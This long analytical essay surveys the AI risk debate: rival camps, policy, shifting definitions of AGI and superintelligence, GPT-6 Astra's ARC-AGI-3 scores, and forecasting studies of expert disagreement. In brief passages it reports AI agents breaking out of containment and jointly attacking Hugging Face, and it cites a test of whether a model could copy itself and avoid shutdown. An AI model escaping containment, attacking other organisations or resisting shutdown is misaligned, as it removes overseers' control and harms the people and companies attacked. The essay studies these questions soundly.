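Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disagreements behind the insults in part to one about how likely somebody is to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The alignment camp thinks this will be possible eventually, while the ethics camp puts the chance at close to zero for the foreseeable future. People who think the chance is that low see money spent on prevention as wasted, and they suspect those who keep asking for it of having another motive. People who think the chance is substantial see working only on bias as futile because it leaves a much larger danger in place. Some of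 the contempt therefore follows from the two estimates, and people could feel it without any loyalty to a group.

The Alignment and Ethics camps also differ over whom to help first. Alignment wants to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while Ethics gives priority to people who are badly off now. But both think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, blame competition between companies for some of the harm, and support many of the same policy proposals. A story about two hostile camps leaves out this common ground. It also leaves out security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians, most of the world outside the rich countries, and anyone who worries about both kinds of harm.

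The paper is weaker as evidence because its writers don't say how they selected their material, which includes academic papers, news articles and social media posts. They also withhold some references to protect the people involved. The source for "pet issues" is one of these, so readers can't check who said it or in what context. The paper lists five kinds of complaint by Ethics about Alignment and only two by Alignment about Ethics. This could reflect who complains more, or only what the three writers had read.

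### Three camps and one European law

In June 2023, four AI researchers publicly debated whether AI poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, for reasons that were hard to reconcile. LeCun expected enormous benefits and thought engineers would solve the problems along the way. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence any time soon, but worried about lost jobs and disinformation.

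A three-sided model of the debate, which circulated online soon afterwards, makes sense of this. It has doomers, boosters like LeCun, and "realists" like Mitchell, who worry most about what powerful people will do with AI. The three camps answer three questions differently:

| Claim | Doomers | Realists | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks that the public underrates | Yes | Yes | No |
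| Extinction should be a big worry now | Yes | No | No |
| Something like AGI may arrive within a few years | Yes | No | Yes |

On each question, two camps agree against the third, and the camp that stands alone is different each time. So if a realist sides with a doomer against a booster one week, and with the booster against the doomer the next, she isn't necessarily an opportunist, because the same opinions give her different allies on different questions.

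The European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, is a good test of the model. It predicts that realists would consider the Act a good start because it deals with harms that already happen. Boosters and doomers would both disagree, but for opposite reasons. Boosters would object that the Act will stifle innovation, and doomers that it focuses on the wrong dangers.

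The model seems right that doomers thought the Act missed the main danger, but wrong about which side they took on it. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI as examples of collaboration between ethics and safety people. So at least some people who thought the Act missed the main danger tried to extend it. A journalist who asked them a yes-or-no question about the Act would have missed this and reported an alliance that didn't exist.

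Readers who discussed the model online soon found people who didn't fit it. One pointed out that LeCun calls large language models an off-ramp on the way to AI and says that nobody has yet built a machine as smart as a cat. LeCun would reject all three claims, which none of the camps does. Another noticed that the model has no place for Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who say in public that AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. The table classes them as doomers, but Altman and Yudkowsky differ on a fourth question, whether anyone can solve the problem while companies keep building.

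Other readers said that "realist" praises people while appearing only to describe them, and that the category groups people who fear China's use of AI with Timnit Gebru and other critics of American technology companies. "Doomer" is also too broad, since it covers everyone from people who want more research to people who want to shut everything down. Another objection was that people who think AI is neither advancing very fast nor very dangerous have little reason to join the argument, so anyone who maps the debate by its participants will miss them.

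The person who proposed the model conceded that he should have distinguished more clearly between positions and people. A friend had asked him which camp he was in, and he realised that his answer depended on the day.

### Three manifestos and the laws they resemble

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also sorts the debate into three groups and chooses one text to represent each. "The Problem", by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people worried about extinction. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, represents critical scholars. The paper reads all three as "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the sociology of science for shared, publicly performed visions of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. It examines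 what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much choice people still have.

MIRI's writers put survival first and want an internationally coordinated "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen puts growth first and treats regulators as an obstacle to the people who build things. DAIR's researchers want communities to decide what technology they need, and they consider choosing not to build something a respectable result.

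Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that Andreessen, DAIR and MIRI are all determinists, though Andreessen and DAIR reject determinism, because each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This stretches the word. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it is not a fatalist, and MIRI's writers ask governments to act because they think acting could work. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they make the narrower point that each text recognises only one kind of remedy and so leaves little room to discuss others.

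Three texts are also a very small sample, and some of the contrasts between them may arise because they are different kinds of text. One is a forecast, one is mostly about economics, and one deals partly with how a research institute should pay and credit the people it works with. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of its own group, so none of the texts represents a person whose p(doom) is 10%.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the three visions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which they read as reflecting the view that more capable models are more dangerous. They consider the language about retaining American leadership in President Trump's 2025 order close to accelerationism. Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks as well as misuse and bias, so it resembles two of the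 visions.

But a resemblance doesn't show influence. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could have come from a reader of MIRI, a lobbyist, or an official who needed a number that companies could look up. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Bakiner (2023), which they cite, comes a little closer to tracing that route. It analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that different interest groups framed their concerns about AI differently. The responses went to the people writing the law, but we can't tell from that what the lawmakers did with them.

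### Does the speaker mean it?

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, are more hostile. They use a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a person who speaks to reach an understanding with others claims that what he says is true, that he means it, and that it is right by norms they share. They apply this test to the argument that a superhuman AGI is possible or even inevitable, and could wipe out humanity if nobody controls it. They think the argument has problems with all three claims.

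On truth, Westerstrand and colleagues object that AI researchers treat intelligence as something matter produces when arranged correctly. They quote the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who point out that a poem consists of stanzas, not ink. This shows at most that the researchers' premise is disputed. The objection would matter a great deal if the danger depended on a machine having a mind, but most companies define AGI by the work a system can do, and a program can break into a hospital's computers without having a mind.

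On sincerity, they note that Altman talks about extinction while running a company whose purpose is to build AGI and which lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. They concede that they can't know what anyone privately thinks and that some people who give these warnings believe them. Their best example is a speech to the United Nations in September 2023 by Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister. He quoted a one-sentence warning about extinction, spoke of the "hundreds" of experts behind it, and called it an "expert consensus". Many other experts disagree with the warning, so calling it a consensus would have misled Dowden's audience about the state of expert opinion even if the warning was correct.

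On rightness, they complain that the warnings rest on Western norms, while AI companies sell their products everywhere and have relied on low-paid workers in Kenya to label data. That is a serious charge against the companies, but it is irrelevant to whether their machines could get out of control.

Westerstrand and colleagues picked their examples and say they did not analyse every public argument of this kind. The claim in their title, that talking about existential risk helps create it, comes from older theory about how talk spreads new technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the standard example of a bank run to explain how this could work. Customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. He argues that competing descriptions of AI can similarly create coalitions and policy demands. The comparison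 holds for investors, who might build AGI sooner because they believe it is near. It works less well for the danger itself, because a machine won't become harder to control just because people expect it to be.

Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping political decisions and locking governments into them, citing remarks by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in September 2023. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat identify four recurring themes in the public statements of influential technology commentators. Both studies start with powerful speakers, which makes it easy to overestimate how much attention everyone else paid to them. If talk of catastrophe did lock in policy, the effect may not have lasted long. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes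 that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions.

### Insults from every side

Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026) calls the people who expect AGI a "cult" and describes the AGI they believe in as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent. OpenAI's definition, for one, requires none of these traits. The word "cult" also merges people who expect such a machine, people who are terrified of it and people who hope to upload their minds into it. It puts Elon Musk in the same group as a civil servant who thinks AGI might arrive in 2032 and wants it tested first.

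People other than the industry's critics also compare their opponents to religious believers. Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* treats both sides this way, describing "cult-like battles between e/acc and doomers". Amodei, who warns about AI himself, complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. It may have, but an outsider who reads his complaint will come away thinking that doomers are cranks, even though many people would call Amodei a doomer too.

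In *Suicidal Compassion*, the safety advocate Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, of recklessness. Hendrycks claims that they imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Critics of AI safety usually attribute this sort of philosophy to safety advocates, so the accusation seems odd to anyone who knows only two camps.

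Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of having been bought, though the source of their funding doesn't make their argument wrong. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, says that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically", and names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as funders.

Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", and Oldenburg and Papyshev add that Andreessen's manifesto associates critics with Luddites and communists. An article in the newsletter Slow Boring objects to this kind of labelling, pointing out that nobody calls people who want to regulate power companies "electricity doomers", even though an unregulated electricity market would cause deadly pollution. The article makes a similar point about the accelerationist side, where very few people long for machines to replace humanity.

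Ethan Zuckerman, an associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote in Prospect that doomers and accelerationists both "sincerely believe" in what they propose (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). His description is fair to both camps but leaves out people who belong to neither.

### Did the left walk out?

Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X in 2025 that the left had "completely abdicated their role in this discussion" about humanity's long-range future. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February 2026, supports his claim with quotations. The Nation compared what an AI "knows" to what a calculator knows. The New Republic wrote that chatbots "simply" predict the next word. The New York Review of Books called them plagiarists, and the writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Much of this goes back to a 2021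 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others, which described language models as "stochastic parrots" and has since been cited around 8,000 times.

The article argues that these writers confuse how a thing works with how much it matters. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, although it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Similarly, a system that must predict the next word well across trillions of cases may have to build some representation of the world the words describe, even though the task sounds trivial. Developers now also train models on which answers people prefer and on working through problems step by step. If AI is only autocomplete, it is hard to explain why it can do so much work, except by saying that everyone has been fooled.

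The argument seems right, but the evidence about the left is thin. A sentence from each of four magazines, a podcast host's joke and a popular social media post can show that the view exists, but not how common it is. Nobody has counted how many articles in those magazines take AI seriously. The article mentions Bernie Sanders as an exception, and there are also disagreements further to the left. Blix argues in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that exposing hype won't be enough, because the fascists he has in mind want power and don't care whether they are consistent. Gebru and the researchers at DAIR have also spent years on AI, though not on the question that Achiam finds interesting.

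One critic, Maréchal, says that until 2025 she saw no reason to waste her time "debating kooks". She changed her mind because she believes the people she calls kooks are now in power. She has returned to the discussion to fight an ideology, and still regards the prediction that AGI is near as hype.

Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who thinks that talk of AGI hides the power of the companies that build it, gives a better reply in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He does go to the meetings, and finds them a lot like "a church service for someone else's faith", although he insists that the people there are well-meaning and not frauds. He reports that people who raise doubts about AGI first apologise for sounding like sceptics. He also says that questions about corporate power count as "political", so nobody wants to hear about the Chevrolet Corvair, whose dangerous design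 led to changes in how manufacturers built cars. Salvaggio describes only his own experience, but if other meetings are like this, some of the people who seem to have walked out may only have stopped talking.

He also thinks that belief in AGI is itself dangerous, because people who expect a superhuman machine within ten years will trust today's fragile ones too much. Later events support this warning but count against his suggestion that many apparent improvements are tricks of presentation. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* recounts how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Good presentation can't explain that. But agents that leave their test and attack another company are certainly not reliable, so the sceptic and the doomer could agree on this point.

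### Judging the claim apart from the camp

In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) take objections that critics such as Gebru have made in the popular press and analyse them as philosophical arguments. Readers can then accept or reject the arguments regardless of who belongs to which camp.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in the magazine Persuasion that as he learned more about where AI might be going, he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers". He gives new information as his reason, so a reader who disagrees can ask what he learned.

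The American Conservative's article is a more awkward case, and perhaps a more convincing one. Its writer, a senior editor at the magazine, admits he thinks the liberal columnist Ezra Klein is right about AI. Many people on the right are coming to agree that "AI doomerism" is foolish or worse, and several of his own colleagues disagree with him. He first insults Klein at some length, and he assures readers that the magazine's staff have not softened their position on immigration. Both look like things he had to do to agree with an opponent in public.

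The editor then turns to Ezra Klein's claim that the physical world increasingly runs on software, that AI agents now act inside that software, and that "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". He checks this against the attack on Hugging Face and decides that it is true. He could have misjudged the attack or how much depends on the software, but those would have been mistakes about AI rather than about Klein.

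## How the words AGI, superintelligence and safety are redefined

Someone who said for years that AGI was decades away and now says it is here may have seen new evidence, or she may have loosened her definition of AGI. A listener can't tell which from the claim alone, but can ask when she expects AGI as she used to define it. If she gives the same date as before, her definition has changed and her forecast hasn't.

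Some speakers have more riding on the bar than others. For OpenAI and Microsoft, it used to decide who could sell what.

### A definition in a contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived, so the companies had to agree on what AGI was. The programmer Simon Willison traced the clause from start to finish in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

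The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A post from The Verge, copied in TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, shows that the contract defined AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does, but required a single "system", not "systems", to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If both definitions are read literally, a thousand specialised programs could together meet the charter's but not the contract's.

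Neither text defines "most", which could refer to jobs, hours or wages. A program that can do any office job but can't fix a sink might pass by one measure and fail by another. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies how to evaluate AI, told the Australian magazine Information Age that what is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

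The companies later used a test that was easier to measure. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test has little to do with intelligence. A machine that could do every job might never pass it if ten competitors sold one just as good, because competition would keep profits down. The reported terms don't suggest that anyone had changed their mind about what machines can do, but the test makes sense as protection for investors, since OpenAI couldn't achieve AGI under the contract until it was able to pay them in full.

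According to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI as early as possible, because it would then regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had a reason to make such an announcement difficult. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes a legal dispute as almost inevitable.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that count as AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. So Microsoft would now lose much less if OpenAI declared AGI. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that nobody had published the panel's criteria or the names of its members. It added that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed companies'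 claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that the new deal removed it. As far as the published terms show, an OpenAI executive could then announce AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights.

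### Definitions from researchers

Researchers have tried to replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale of levels. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "emerging" AGI to superhuman AI and put ChatGPT at the lowest level. Fortune (2024) contrasted it with OpenAI's five levels, the highest of which is AI that can do the work of an organisation. A scale is more informative than a yes or no, but it also lets two people use "AGI" for machines that are several levels apart.

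The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system that has memorised every textbook but needs a million examples to learn a card game would not count as AGI under this definition, even if it made a lot of money.

These definitions give different answers, or none, when applied to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

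| Definition | What decides it | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No published test covers most work |
| OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans" | Not specified | Depends on which humans, and at what |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement of 2023, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | No longer matters to the contract |
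| Google DeepMind researchers, 2023 | A ladder of performance across many tasks | ChatGPT already stood on the lowest rung |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize says it is not claiming this |

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI got headlines about AGI from the launch of GPT-6 Astra without having to defend a definition of the term. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing about the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says only that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with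 a 99.9% score".

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. Testing a model requires a harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes the model writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

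| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol had used the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored with the standard harness, and admits that the site's earlier coverage had repeated OpenAI's comparison. Even the fair comparison shows a very large improvement in one generation.

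OpenAI had already made a reasonable case for its set-up in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each time. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A person playing the same games remembers her earlier thoughts, so it seems odd to call a model less intelligent because the harness deleted its reasoning.

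ARC Prize replies, in effect, that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models on equal terms, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. Neither score is misleading if the reader knows what it measures.

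In ARC Prize's test, "human level" means matching the people who completed a given game level, which is a higher standard than an ordinary player would reach. The standard is the median number of actions those people took, so people who gave up don't count. Astra beat that median on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

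Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because few people play unfamiliar puzzle games for a living. Astra scored much lower on the tasks in the launch table that look more like jobs, with 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of office work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show that Astra falls short of people either. OpenAI's best result is on the test tied to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, and ARC Prize declined to conclude that Astra is AGI.

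The foundation hadn't changed its standard to do so. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its staff did change their view of AI's abilities, while keeping the same definition of AGI. They had expected that AI would go on needing many more actions than people to solve a new game, and they now say that this was wrong and call Astra a step change. An organisation that exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI has an interest in there being a gap, though publishing the 99.9% score went against that interest.

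Critics also benefit from the standard they choose. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a machine could fail at a few of those and still do most people's jobs. His stronger objection is that the test measures only one part of intelligence.

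Altman's position has been less clear. Shortly before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said it was "sort of" here. Gizmodo suspects that OpenAI plays the word down when rivals are ahead and revives it for its own launches. It cites Altman's remark that AGI is "not a super useful term", which it dates to "earlier this year". But The Decoder had quoted the remark in 2025 and dated it to August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. Unless he repeated it in 2026, Altman was playing the word down around a big OpenAI launch, which doesn't fit Gizmodo's suspicion.

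In March 2025, OpenAI also announced a real change of view, saying that it used to think of AGI as a sudden moment and now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 gave AGI less prominence than its charter had. OpenAI may have played down the term because it now believed in gradual progress, or because it was tired of being asked about it.

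### Superintelligence with an adjective

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement covers AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This very high bar suits a call for prohibition, because people who use ChatGPT every day can still sign. The signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

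Companies that want to build superintelligence have added adjectives to the word. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, to help people reach their own goals. "Personal" implies that customers will own the machine and makes superintelligence sound like a product, but it doesn't specify how capable the machine will be or whether its owner could stop it.

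Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, followed in November with "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people and stays within limits. The aim is admirable, but the definition assumes the hardest problem, keeping such AI under control, is already solved. A system that escaped its makers' control would not count as humanist superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous.

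The terms AGI and superintelligence also help companies sell shares. SpaceX told investors in 2026 that the industry was on the verge of AGI or superintelligence, and Maréchal considers this claim a major part of the company's pitch.

President Trump objected to the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence". In a poll on X, he offered his followers "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" as alternatives, and called such names "far more elegant and accurate". Mother Jones reported this during the White House's attacks on people who warn about AI. None of these names adds information about what the machines can do, so the proposal would change only the name.

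On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which a company could set up for the AI it already sells. A few days earlier the US government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. According to the American account, both governments agreed to the term. China said it valued the US government's use of the term, but in its own statement it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

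In these official titles, "super intelligence" seems to mean little more than AI. Someone who learns the term from the Accord may read the October 2025 statement as a demand to ban today's chatbots. The statement's signatories will have to explain their position again, even though it has not changed.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that its work wouldn't change, but also that it had a renewed focus. Both statements were partly true. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Oldenburg and Papyshev's description of an institute that studies both bias and catastrophe therefore fits the old name better.

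But the institute kept testing advanced models and studying how people might lose control of them. In July 2025 it launched an international fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which most people in the field would call safety. Little except the name had changed for people worried about extinction, but the institute had become much less useful to people worried about biased welfare algorithms.

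The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that mentions neither safety nor security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. Two of its duties had more to do with competition between countries: looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI, and guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Later that year it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, measuring how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist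 Party's claims.

Neither government justified its decision with new evidence that bias was less harmful than it had thought. Both had changed their priorities. The new names made the change in the US look smaller than it was, and may have exaggerated the change in the UK.

### Does a vague word close off the argument?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". The argument is that if a machine that can solve any problem is coming, building it takes priority over everything else. The institute's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI has the better chance. His reasoning leaves out how AI would get governments to cooperate, and it makes political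 work on climate look pointless in the meantime.

AI Now also argues that talk of AGI shifts authority from people with practical experience to engineers. A nurse knows a lot about whether a program helps on her ward, but if people believe AGI is about to transform medicine, they will ask engineers instead. AI Now accuses people who warn of extinction of helping the industry, because they too describe AI as immensely powerful, and because their warnings reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Some newspaper debates may present only those two options, but a proposal for outside testing of models doesn't call for either.

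A later proof weakens part of the AI Now Institute's case. The institute called mathematics tests such as FrontierMath narrow and said they showed only that models could answer closed questions. OpenAI has since published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier result was 240, and there was no answer key for the new one. AI Now is also inconsistent in saying that AGI is too poorly defined to argue about while citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce it.

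A vague word can still name something real. There is no agreed population at which a town becomes a city, but a mayor who expects two million new residents should still start building sewers. Similarly, a government can prepare for machines that do most office work without deciding which of them will be the first AGI. A vague word is good enough for a warning, but it works poorly as a trigger in a contract or a law, as Microsoft and OpenAI found with their contract.

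This reply doesn't address AI Now's complaint about priorities. Even if AGI arrives next year, hospitals will have to decide this year which programs to buy, and the nurse will still know things about her ward that the engineers don't. But the complaint is also no reason to think AGI is far away. When a speaker uses the word to end an argument, others can usually bring the speaker back to it by asking what the machine will be able to do, by when, and how that affects the decision at hand.

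## Studies of expert disagreement: is it loyalty, interest or different reasoning?

Experts who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree widely about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of doom that run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of this spread is probably due to people meaning different outcomes by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number.

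If loyalty to a camp explained the rest of the disagreement, experts who spent weeks reviewing the evidence together would still disagree afterward, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, AI specialists gave much higher odds of extinction than "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Scott Alexander later suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

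*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up on AI alone, run as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and by other people in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Opinion, expertise and community therefore overlapped almost completely, so the study can't show which of them matters. It also can't show how common either view is, because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly.

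The study by Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe in advance as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. But some of the arguments it reports are only about extinction, which confused a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This reader's estimates were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but the reader thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

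| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

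The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not only because of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' estimates hardly changed. This probably wasn't due to misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

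The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues found a more general disagreement underlying these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

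These reasons are about AI, or at least about how to think about it, which counts against the simplest version of the loyalty explanation. The answers about the next thousand years also count against it, since a person whose identity depended on AI being harmless would hardly put the chance of severe harm at 30%. This question was broader than the first because it included a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the groups didn't simply agree about the risk of extinction over a longer period. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was right to call the result surprising.

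Some of the sceptics disliked their label too. One put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when writing about the other group, because he considered himself concerned. Another said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A third thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, so a politician who heard he was an AI sceptic would misjudge which policies he supported.

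### What would have changed their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates a lot. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%.

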